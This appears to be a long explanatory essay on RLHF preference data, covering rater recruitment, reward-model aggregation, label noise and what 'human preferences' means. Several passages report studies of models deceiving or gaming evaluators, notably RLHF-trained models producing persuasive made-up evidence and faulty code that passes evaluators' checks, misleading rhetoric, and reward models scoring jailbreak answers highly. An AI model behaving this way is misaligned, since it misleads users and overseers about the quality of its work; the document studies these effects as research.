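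OpenAI found a closer match between its own standard and the public's choices. It had a version of GPT-5 rank the answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with those rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. In response, OpenAI changed parts of the Spec and rejected or postponed other proposed changes. OpenAI chose the prompts, and it acknowledges that training on human preferences probably affected how its model interpreted the Spec, so the model's rankings and the participants' choices were not fully independent.

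### What people say they value

Before their conversations, PRISM's participants rated how important various qualities were in an AI model, from 0 to 100. They largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings between 86 and 89. Ratings for reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54 and were spread much more widely across the scale.

After each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite model had done on the same qualities and how much each quality had influenced their choice. The two ratings were strongly correlated, except for safety. Both were at most weakly correlated with participants' survey answers.

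People may choose according to their values even if their ratings of those values don't predict their choices well. A person may care about accuracy in general and then ask for a poem. All four answers may be equally accurate, so something else decides the choice. And if nearly everyone rates accuracy close to 90, small differences in those ratings can't predict much. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversation, the models or the task design may explain the mismatch.

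The later ratings are also people's own accounts of why they chose an answer, and Wu's experiment casts doubt on such accounts. So PRISM shows that people's general statements of values poorly predict the reasons they give in a particular case, but it is less clear whether those reasons drove the choice.

### The limit set by the options shown

Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues at Meta illustrate this with a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. Suppose 40 of 100 raters would choose a religious reply if they saw one, but all four answers are secular. The dataset will record 100 choices among secular answers, including 40 from people who would have preferred a religious one. Hiring another 1,000 raters from more countries would not reveal that a religious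 reply was missing.

The Meta researchers checked how often this happens by having 21 models answer the survey's 60 prompts. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell on the secular and self-expression side. Only 41% of survey participants had scores within the range the models covered or further in that direction. This figure excludes cases where participants chose the ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model over the specially written ones, so it may understate how many people were happy with what models usually produce.

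When the researchers took four answers from the same model, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time. If every answer were equally likely to be traditional, the 15% figure would mean that about 4% of answers were traditional and that only about 8% of ordinary two-answer comparisons offered a choice between a traditional answer and another kind.

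The models could write traditional and survival answers when asked for variety. When the researchers told a single model to produce four responses representing "diverse values", without naming any, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose to 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely.

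They then tested whether the options affect what a chatbot can learn. An AI judge took the place of a rater who always wanted, say, the more traditional answer, and labelled three versions of the PRISM data:

- Answers that one Llama model had written independently of one another
- PRISM's original answers from 21 models
- Sets of deliberately varied answers from one Llama model

Chatbots trained on either of the first two versions barely moved towards the chosen value and beat the untrained model only about half the time. Those trained on the varied answers won about 70–90% of the time. Even secular and self-expression values became easier to learn, although the models already leaned towards them. A chatbot can't learn whether a rater prefers secular answers from a choice between two equally secular ones.

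The same AI judge labelled the data and assessed the results, so the experiment doesn't show how well a chatbot would learn from real people with mixed and changeable tastes. But keeping the same judge does isolate the effect of the options well. One model told to vary its output did better than 21 models answering independently, so using many models doesn't guarantee varied answers.

Community Alignment uses this method for its opening answers, and OpenAI's studies similarly had a model list different viewpoints before writing the answers. A person or a model still has to decide which differences are worth showing. CoVal partly avoids this problem because participants could write criteria that none of the four answers met. However, only the person who wrote a criterion rated it, so the ratings don't show whether anyone else agreed.

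### What broader recruitment repairs

Broader recruitment mainly adds judgements from people whom the early datasets barely included, and the new datasets record who gave each one. Anthropic's helpful and harmless data has one rater per prompt and doesn't identify them, so nobody can check whether a different rater would have chosen a different label. Community Alignment has at least ten raters for each of 2,582 prompts. According to Coyne, representative selection is also one of the conditions for treating raters as having any authority over how a chatbot behaves.

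Guidelines affect a diverse group of raters in the same way as a narrow one. PRISM avoids this effect by giving its participants no guidelines, but they may then have interpreted the task in different ways.

Surface features still affect scores. Longer answers scored higher, even though Kirk and colleagues had asked PRISM's models to keep answers to 50 words. Numbered answers and answers that ended with a question also scored higher, while refusals scored lower. These and similar features explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

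Recruiting raters from varied backgrounds also doesn't give them more time to check facts. The typical DICES rater spent two minutes on a conversation and all the questions about it. Raters recruited for diversity can also be as inconsistent in their own scoring as anyone else. Ghafouri and colleagues found that PRISM participants gave very different scores to identical answers.

Quality checks can remove some of the diversity that recruitment added. When Homan and colleagues cleaned the DICES data, they treated unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as one warning sign. They inspected suspicious raters' answers by hand before removing 31 people, which should have protected some raters with unusual views. But a careful rater whose views are rare in the group can still be hard to tell from a careless one.

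## What the reward model makes of mixed labels

A reward model has to give each answer a single score even when raters disagree. If 75% of raters choose answer A over answer B, the Bradley-Terry formula puts A 1.10 points ahead, but different groups of raters can produce that split. Every rater may lean towards A and choose it three times out of four. Three-quarters of them may always choose A while the rest always choose B. Or half may always choose A while the other half have no view and guess, which adds 25 percentage points to A's share.

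With one label per rater, the data look the same in all three cases. Asking everyone a second time would tell them apart:

| Raters | Same answer both times | B both times |
|---|---|---|
| All choose A three times in four | 62.5% | 6.25% |
| 75% always choose A, 25% always choose B | 100% | 25% |
| 50% always choose A, 50% guess | 75% | 12.5% |

Personalising the chatbot would help if a quarter of people always prefer B, but not if the votes for B come from guessing. Real groups probably include both preference and guessing, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

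### Counting votes instead of benefits

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, instructions or mood. They prove that when there is hidden context, a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, so real reward models only approximate this ranking.

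The Borda count depends on how often an answer wins, but not on how much anyone gains from it. Suppose that 60 of 100 people gain 1 unit from A and nothing from B, while the other 40 gain 10 units from B and nothing from A. The average benefit is 0.6 units for A and 4.0 for B. But if everyone chooses the answer that benefits them more, A gets 60% of the labels and a score 0.41 points above B's. This gap would be the same if the 40 people each gained 1,000 units from B.

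Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need the money.

The Borda count doesn't always follow the majority either. Suppose that 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its count is 0.60. B loses to A but beats C every time, so its count is (0.40 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.70. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the reward model puts B first and predicts that about 58% of raters would choose B over A, although 60% chose A. If C weren't in the data, the model would put A first.

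A voting rule like this also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. In the example, the 60% who favour A could make A win by pretending to prefer C to B, which would cut B's count to 0.40. But a paid rater who never learns the scores has little reason to do this.

Wavering can reveal something about how strong a preference is. If the raters in the first example wavered as the Bradley-Terry formula describes, those with 1 unit at stake would choose A only 73% of the time. Those with 10 units at stake would almost never choose it, so B would win with 56% of the labels. But if the 60 people gained 3 units from A instead of 1, they would choose it 95% of the time. A would then win with 57% of the labels, although B would still be better by 2.2 units on average.

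Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the proof to raters whose choices are inconsistent, and finds that a developer would need some information about the raters to recover it. An exception is when raters' differences from the average are independent and follow the same pattern for every answer. Ordinary random error often fits this description, but opinions about the Pell Grant don't, because they vary far more than opinions about, say, how to format an essay.

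Some developers may not want to maximise average benefit anyway. It's hard to compare one person's 10 units of benefit with another's 1, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Counting votes is a defensible choice, but developers who fit a reward model in the usual way make it without having to think about it.

### Two sets of instructions in one dataset

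Hidden context can also come from the developer. Anthropic's public data combines labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, and an ordinary reward model is trained on both without any indication of which is which. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on the whole, then tested the models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

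| Training labels | Harmful answer scored above the safe one | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model rates helpfulness almost as well as the first model, but it scores the harmful answer higher on a quarter of the jailbreaks, probably because that answer does more of what the user asked.

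The researchers propose estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. An answer that is very helpful but also harmful should then have a wide range. In one version, they compared answers by a score near the bottom of the range, which reduced the share of successful jailbreaks from 32.1% to 13.4% without lowering accuracy on helpfulness (66.2%). This could be useful when nobody recorded the hidden context, for instance if raters understood the same guidelines differently.

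### Scores for contested pairs

A reward model could in principle show that raters disagree about two answers by giving them similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this happens in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They trained some reward models on the majority's choice for each pair and others on every individual label. They then used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert each model's scores into the probability that a rater would choose the higher-scoring answer. The table gives the average probabilities.

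| | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on the winner | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Raters' preferences diverged | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Most raters declared a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |

The models were about as confident on pairs where raters disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. Training on all the labels made them less confident on both, but hardly improved their ability to distinguish the two. They did better with ties, perhaps because answers of similar quality often look alike, while answers that divide raters can look very different.

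A probability of 66% for a contested pair may be right. If three of four raters choose A and one strongly prefers B, the pair counts as contested, but 75% is a reasonable estimate of the share of raters who prefer A. The model fails more clearly on the agreed pairs, where the probability should be much higher. A reward model that can't predict when raters will agree has to give moderate probabilities to all pairs.

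Replacing the reward model with an AI judge doesn't reliably solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues had one compare the same answers, with ties allowed. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.8% of contested pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often in contested pairs (57.3%) than in agreed ones (64.6%).

### Rewards with a spread

Zhang and colleagues improved on the method Siththaranjan and colleagues had proposed. Their reward model gives each answer an average score and a measure of spread, which together describe a bell curve. The difference between two answers' scores also follows a bell curve. The researchers count a difference of less than 0.5 points as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training adjusts the curves so that the area under the difference curve in each range matches the share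 of raters who gave that verdict.

Suppose A scores 1 point higher than B on average. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 68% of raters should slightly prefer A, 16% should significantly prefer it, and almost nobody should prefer B. If the standard deviation is 3, about 43% should significantly prefer A and 20% should significantly prefer B. An ordinary reward model could assign the same score gap in both cases.

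The researchers used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well each method spots contested pairs. AUROC is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. For ordinary reward models, the researchers treated a small gap between a pair's scores as a sign of disagreement. These models scored 0.40 to 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

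The model with a spread reached 0.62 on MultiPref, about 0.16 higher than an ordinary model trained on majority labels. A related model, which predicts how many raters will give each score from 1 to 5, reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2, a similar gain. Ordinary accuracy on MultiPref was almost the same with the spread (66.4%) as without it (66.3%).

These models are still far from reliable, since an AUROC of 0.65 means they get the order wrong about a third of the time. They may be good enough to find pairs for a person to check. When the researchers used one to pick the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test made from real requests to chatbots, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing.

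### What happens when labels are wrong

Labels can also differ because some are mistakes. To measure how much this matters, Wu swapped the winner and loser in some of Anthropic's comparisons before training two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. On unaltered test data, Wu then measured accuracy, which is how often a model scored the raters' choice higher, and the margin, which is how much higher it scored that choice on average.

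Swapping labels at random can shrink the gap between two responses' scores without changing which response scores higher. If 75% of labels favour response A, swapping 30% of all labels lowers A's share to 60% and the gap in scores from 1.10 to 0.41. Swapping about 23% halves the gap. A stays ahead until half the labels are swapped.

Wu's reward models behaved much like this. Swapping 16.3% of labels halved the smaller model's margin, while the larger model's margin halved at 32.6%. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%, so a developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss the drop in margin.

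A smaller margin isn't serious in itself. If every gap shrinks by half, the developer can halve β, the weight on the RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting model, and training will change the chatbot just as much. The changes in how the reward model ranked answers are more worrying. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model's ranking reversed on about 11% of test pairs. Since accuracy barely changed, roughly 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right.

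The scores also followed length more closely as the labels got worse. For the smaller model, the correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. With half the labels swapped, it fell back to 0.15, but the rank correlation was 0.39. At that point the labels contained no information about which answers people liked, so this link to length can't have come from the raters and probably came from the model or the training process.

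Wu also had each version of the reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers, and used the version trained on the original labels to judge the picks. The version trained with half the labels swapped picked no better than chance. Its own scores for its picks still rose as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen what looked like steady progress.

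It also matters which labels are wrong. Wu's swaps nearly destroyed the signal when applied to the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, but left most of it intact when applied to the 30% with the largest. Raters are also most likely to waver on close pairs. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports an apparently opposite result, that flipping the labels of the pairs with the weakest preferences improved the reward model. But that study had already identified many of those labels as probably wrong, so flipping them would have corrected errors, while Wu's swaps mostly added them.

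### The case for noisy labels

A reward model can perform well even when some labels are wrong. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models performed about as well as before until 30–40% of labels had been flipped at random. Flipping some labels also brought one overconfident model's predicted probabilities closer to its actual accuracy. The average gap fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when 30% of labels were flipped.

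In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.3% on RewardBench when trained on the original labels, and 80.4% after the researchers replaced a quarter of them with random ones. A random replacement sometimes matches the original label, so this does less damage than flipping a quarter of the labels.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, is less robust. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that DPO's accuracy fell quickly as the share of flipped labels rose, while the accuracy of methods designed to tolerate wrong labels fell less.

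The defence depends on the raters' mistakes being independent. If each rater is right 75% of the time, the majority vote of nine raters will be right 95% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 75% of the time when they all make the same errors.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares these two kinds of error in models trained with DPO on Anthropic's data. With the original labels, accuracy was 63.3%. Flipping 10% of them at random reduced it to 62.3%, but flipping 10% according to the answers' length reduced it to 51.7%, barely better than guessing. Flipping 40% by length should have done more harm, but accuracy was no worse (52.0%), so the effect may be somewhat smaller than it looks. Still, this suggests that raters with a shared bias toward longer answers could do much more damage than the same number of careless raters.

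### When the answers become harder to judge

Raters are especially likely to share errors when they can't check an answer, because a convincing mistake will fool many of them. Training could make this worse by teaching the chatbot to write such mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF.

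In the reading task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people recruited through Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on Arena votes. They had too few human judgements to do the same for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, which was close to how the students checked programs.

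| Training | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models were hardly any better at the tasks, but evaluators approved of their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The evaluators put in at least as much effort as before. They still used the full three minutes on the reading questions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs. The models' made-up evidence was more convincing after training, and their arguments were more consistent. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

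Chandna, Fluri and Carroll seriously challenge these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that the reward models for reading never received the passage, so these models could reward an argument for being plausible but not for being correct. The software also cut the passages so short that, by an AI model's estimate, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. A model that can't find the right answer can increase its reward only by arguing better for a guess.

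Chandna and colleagues reran the training with Arena votes, using a newer model, full passages and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again, accuracy fell back to near chance, so access to the passage accounts for much of the improvement. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the models for the other two rows of the table. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information by design, since real evaluators can't read everything either.

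That reply has some merit, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take about 15 minutes to read, but the evaluators had only three. The experiment is good evidence that training a model to satisfy a judge who can't check its answers can make its mistakes more persuasive. But it provides little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF, where a competent developer would let both the chatbot and the reward model see the document.

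*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that RLHF made a model both more popular and more misleading. The share of answers with a perfect rating rose to more than 80%, but in a test based on a marketplace, the model more often used empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### What a comparison might express

All of these results depend on what a developer assumes raters do when they choose. The standard method assumes that raters judge what they are shown, with some random error. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, compare this with two other assumptions, using examples of robots and cars.

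Suppose a rater watches two short clips of a robot. In one, the robot takes a safe path that earns 0 points. In the other, it takes a risky path that leads to a further decision, worth 10 points if the robot chooses correctly and −10 if it chooses wrongly. Both clips end before the robot has earned or lost anything.

- A rater who judges only the outcome so far has no reason to prefer either clip.
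- A rater who compares each action with the best one available, and expects perfect decisions afterwards, prefers the risky path because it can lead to 10 points.
- A rater who considers what this robot can actually do may prefer either. If the rater thinks it will decide correctly 90% of the time, the risky path is worth 8 points on average. At 40%, it is worth −2.

A developer who assumes the wrong kind of rater will misinterpret the label. Even when the developer's assumption is right, the rater's belief may be wrong. If the rater expects the robot to succeed 90% of the time and it succeeds only 40% of the time, training on the label will teach the robot to take a path on which it usually fails.

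To test whether such beliefs affect people's choices, Dandekar and colleagues showed some participants a video of a self-driving car driving well and others a video of it crashing. A third group saw neither. Everyone then compared pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, faster in one and more cautiously in the other. Participants who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen the good driving did (p = 0.015).

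The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. After attention checks and balancing the groups, the researchers analysed only 138 of the 259 participants, and they used only the choices people felt extremely confident about. This is modest evidence that beliefs about a machine's abilities influence preferences, and it comes from driving videos rather than chatbot answers.

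Similar beliefs could easily affect comparisons of chatbot answers. In Anthropic's example of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta, a rater who thinks the assistant can look up prices has good reason to choose the answer that quotes $317. A rater who knows the assistant has no internet access should choose the one saying that it can't check prices. Both raters want an accurate price and differ only in what they believe about the assistant. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a model's known limitations, or regularly showing them what the current version can do.

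## What "learning human preferences" can mean

A developer can fit a reward model without deciding what raters express when they choose. But the question matters when someone says that a chatbot has learned human preferences, because this could be a modest claim about predicting raters' choices or a much larger one about what people value.

The earlier painkiller example shows how much these claims differ. Answer A tells the user they can take paracetamol as well as ibuprofen and gives doses, while answer B warns about liver disease and recommends asking a pharmacist instead. Suppose that the only instruction in the guidelines is to mark the better answer, that 75 of 100 raters mark A, and that the reward model scores A 1.10 points above B.

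### A forecast of what raters will mark

On the most modest reading, the model has learned to predict that about three in four raters like these, working under these instructions, will mark A. The prediction is about what raters will mark, not what they think, so it can be right even if some of the 75 were guessing or in a hurry.

The evidence supports this reading fairly well. Developers usually test a reward model on labels they kept out of its training. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) reports roughly 60–75% agreement between reward models and people in the early OpenAI and Anthropic papers. That is better than it sounds, because when raters split 75 to 25, even a model that always picks the more popular answer will match a randomly chosen rater only 75% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' tests showed that reward models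 are worse at predicting the size of the split.

The test labels usually come from the same project as the training labels, so a good result doesn't show how well the model would predict the choices of pharmacists or people with liver disease. Lambert and colleagues add that the test is unlikely to expose conflicts between raters. They recommend more controlled tests, such as checking whether an answer keeps its score when someone rewords it without changing its meaning.

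Being able to predict raters' marks is also no reason to train a chatbot on the predictions. If the 75 raters marked A only because they had no time to read B, the model could predict their marks perfectly, but a chatbot trained on those marks would be no better. In his lecture, Lambert calls this an objective mismatch, because developers train the reward model to classify preferences accurately but want a better chatbot. To justify the training, they need a further claim about what the marks represent.

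### Preference as a pattern of choices

Economists have a theory in which raters' choices don't need to stand for anything else. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed that economics drop "utility", an unobservable quantity of satisfaction, and work from people's choices alone, an idea that became revealed preference theory. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) separates three things that go by this name: a research programme, a rule that economists should use only choices as evidence, and a definition. Under the definition, "someone prefers A to B" just means that they would choose A in some circumstances where B is available. If 75 of 100 raters choose A, then by this definition 75 raters prefer A under those conditions, and there is no hidden attitude that the developer could misjudge.

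Economists proved that if a person's choices are consistent enough, each option can be given a number so that the person always chooses the option with the highest number. They use these numbers to predict choices the person has not yet faced, much as a reward model scores answers that no rater has seen.

The best-known test of consistency is the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a person chooses A when B is available, they must never choose B and reject A from any other set that contains both. Under this axiom, a rater who marks A over B may switch to a third answer, C, when it is added, but may not switch to B.

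People sometimes break this rule for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a guest who would rather stay for tea than go home, but leaves in a hurry when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The guest learned something about the host from the extra option. Similarly, a rater who favours A might switch to B if a third answer with a dangerously high dose reminds them that chatbots can get doses wrong. This could have happened in the InstructGPT project, where raters ranked several answers at once.

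Researchers can rarely test the axiom with preference data, because few raters see a pair twice and pairs taken from a single ranking can't contradict one another. When people did judge pairs again, they changed their verdicts often enough that a strict version of the axiom would fail in many cases. A looser version requires only that the probability of choosing A over B stay stable. This is more realistic, but the probability may change with the instructions, the time available or the wording of the question.

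A defender could include these conditions in the description of the options. If a rater marks A under one set of guidelines and B under another, the choices are then consistent, because "A when helpfulness comes first" and "A when harmlessness comes first" count as different options. But the more conditions the description includes, the less we can infer from the choice about what a user at home with a headache, who has no guidelines, would prefer.

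Beliefs cause a similar problem. Beck repeats an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste, thinking it is avocado. Anyone who concludes that Sam prefers wasabi will probably mispredict what Sam does next. If answer A gave the wrong dose and raters assumed it was right, their marks would be a poor guide to what they would choose after checking. Beliefs about the machine may matter too, as in the driving experiment by Dandekar and colleagues.

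Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) replies that economists need beliefs only to describe the options correctly, and can still treat preference as behaviour. On this view, Sam chose what looked like avocado, and the raters chose an answer that looked accurate. This preserves the definition, but a preference dataset contains only the text of the answer, so the developer would have to find out separately what the rater believed about it.

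Preference labels also differ from the choices that economists usually study. A shopper who picks an apple gets the apple, while a paid rater who picks answer A gets money and doesn't need the answer. Strictly, the rater's choice shows which label they preferred to submit. If getting more work depends on how often their labels agree with other people's, they may not choose the answer they think is better. People who ask their own questions on Arena or compare two answers in ChatGPT are closer to the shopper, because they can use the answer.

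Beck also discusses a more general objection, that a preference can't explain a choice if the two are the same thing. "The raters marked A because they prefer A" would then mean only that they marked A because they marked A. A developer who wants to know whether the raters would also mark a similar answer about aspirin needs to know more about why they chose A.

### Readings of something stable

Many philosophers think that preferences are states of mind that lie behind choices. Dietrich and List (2012) defend this view in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* and compare these states to electrons, which are real although nobody observes them directly. On this view, a label is indirect evidence of a rater's preference, like a reading from an instrument. If labels reliably reflect preferences, the reward model has learned that most raters favour the fuller answer.

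Ghafouri and colleagues give three conditions for this to be a reasonable approximation. Raters must share an understanding of what they are judging, their views must last, and the interface must record those views without systematic distortion. The painkiller comparison may fail all three. Some raters will take "better" to mean more useful to this user, and others safer for anyone who might read it. Few people have a settled view on how cautious a chatbot should be about paracetamol. If the interface doesn't allow ties, raters with no preference must still pick a response.

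One reply is that developers can deal with this statistically, by estimating how reliable each rater is and how difficult each pair is, and adjusting the scores. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such statistical models exist, but argue that different problems need different remedies. They say developers should discard or give less weight to answers from people with no view, interpret views formed on the spot with caution, and rewrite confusing questions.

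Choices alone often can't show which remedy a case needs. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the model of imperfect choice that AI researchers most often use. For two answers, it is the Bradley-Terry formula with an extra factor, k:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(uA − uB)))

Here uA and uB are the values the rater places on the answers, and k measures how reliably the rater picks the one they value more. When k is 0, the rater picks at random. A 75% chance of choosing A means only that k(uA − uB) is about 1.10. The rater could value A 1 unit more with a k of 1.10, or 10 units more with a k of 0.11. In principle, the rater could value B 1 unit more with a k of −1.10, meaning they tend to pick the answer they value less.

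Nobody seriously believes that raters try to choose the worse answer, but the labels alone can't rule it out without an assumption about people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour assuming that people use their limited time and attention sensibly, which would give more weight to choices made after longer thought. That seems reasonable, though the time a rater takes is only a rough measure of how carefully they chose.

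A rater may also have no complete preference to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several reasons why a person may be unable to rank two options. A rater who doesn't know how dangerous paracetamol is for people with liver disease could look it up and then rank the answers. Another might think it over and settle on either answer. A third may have no common scale for comparing convenience to many people with serious harm to a few. If they have to choose, all three produce labels that look like any others.

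In their discussion, Ghafouri and colleagues go further and suggest that in many areas the preference does not exist before someone asks. This is a problem for the measurement reading. Repeating a question can reveal that there was no stable preference to measure, but it can't turn a passing judgement into a lasting one. The reading is more plausible where the evidence shows consistency, as it did for the harmless request about executives' education.

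### What job the rater is doing

Coyne instead starts by asking why a developer should give any weight to a rater's judgement. Suppose the chatbot's lead designer reads both painkiller answers and thinks B is better, although 75 of 100 raters marked A. What the designer should do depends on which of three roles the raters have.

If annotators are there to apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, their job is to choose as the designers would have, and the designers can overrule them when they choose differently. A reward model trained on the annotators' choices then learns an approximation of company policy, which is a poor one in the cases where the designers would have overruled them.

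Raters may instead provide evidence about a fact, such as whether A is sound medical advice, or about public opinion, such as whether most people find it acceptable for a chatbot to give dosage advice. The designer would be irrational to ignore 75 marks for A, but may still have stronger evidence for B.

If the raters have authority, their decision gives the designer a reason to make the chatbot answer like A, even if the designer still believes that B is better. Similarly, the losing side in an election has a reason to accept the result even if it has not changed its mind. Coyne thinks a single rater lacks this authority, which requires a random or representative group and probably also the company's consent.

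Each role calls for a different project. The table applies Coyne's recommendations to the painkiller comparison.

| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about public opinion | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to select | People likely to judge as the designers would | People with relevant knowledge, such as pharmacists | A representative sample, or people who know what others think | A random, representative sample |
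| What to ask | Which answer best fits company policy? | Which answer gives sound medical advice? | Which answer would most people find acceptable? | Should the chatbot give doses in cases like this? |
| How to check the labels | Compare them with the designers' own, or with one another | Compare them with one another | Don't use agreement as the test | Don't use agreement as the test |
| How to combine them | Usually one overall verdict | Usually one overall verdict | Keep the share on each side | Decide what is fair, perhaps starting from majority rule |

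The last two rows depend on whether there is a standard for raters to meet. If 75 of 100 pharmacists say that A is sound, the other 25 may well be wrong, so it usually makes sense to go with the majority. But a developer who asks 100 members of the public whether A is acceptable wants to know that they split 75 to 25, and recording only that A won loses that information.

Developers can't combine extension with authority, because authority depends on the raters' independence. Suppose a company recruits 100 people to represent the public, drops those who disagree with its designers, trains the rest on worked examples, and overrules any choices it disagrees with. The data may accurately record what the company wants, but the company can't claim that the public decided.

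Other combinations can work. If the designers' policy is to follow medical evidence, they can extend it by hiring raters who know medicine. Evidence and authority also fit together fairly well. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, in which people have reason to accept a verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because of how courts select jurors.

Coyne places InstructGPT, whose makers wrote that it followed their own preferences, under extension. He places Anthropic's early assistant under evidence, although the researchers' Slack discussions of difficult cases mixed their own judgement into that evidence. By Coyne's definitions, OpenAI's more recent survey of the public was probably closer to evidence about public opinion than to an exercise of authority, because the company rejected some of the changes that came out of it.

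A company that says its raters have one of these roles but uses them in another may mislead people about who is responsible. If the chatbot harms someone with liver disease, the company could say it deferred to the public, when it had chosen raters who shared its views. Coyne compares this to "agency laundering".

His main recommendation is to split the task up. People with medical knowledge should judge whether the dose is correct, and the company can decide the tone of the answer. It is harder to say who should decide how much risk to accept on behalf of strangers. Reasonable people may disagree about that, so there is a case for asking a representative group. A single mark for A mixes all three judgements. Splitting them costs more, and the developer must then decide how much each should count, but every reward model already gives them some weight, whether or not anyone chose it.

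### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to making preferences the goal. They call "preference" a thin concept because it only ranks two options. The ranking could reflect what someone would choose, what they like, or what they judge best overall, and it leaves out their reasons.

The reasons matter when the case changes. Suppose the user adds that they drink heavily. Raters who chose A because they thought the risk was small may now choose B, while those who like complete answers may stay with A. The original labels don't distinguish these two groups. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that to predict what people would endorse in new cases, an AI system needs to model how people apply concepts such as helpfulness and safety, and how they trade them off or fail to.

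They also doubt that most labels record personal preferences. The InstructGPT raters judged how well an answer followed the user's instructions, and so how good it was as an answer of that kind. A rater with a healthy liver might want answer A for themselves but still mark B as better because they think a good assistant should be more careful with strangers.

They therefore think AI systems should follow standards suited to their role and negotiated by the people affected. For a general assistant, they suggest the ideal of a good human assistant, who doesn't presume to know what someone wants, respects their right to make hard choices and considers other people's interests. RLHF already works somewhat like this, they argue, because raters apply standards such as harmlessness. Here they mainly object to describing the result as alignment with preferences.

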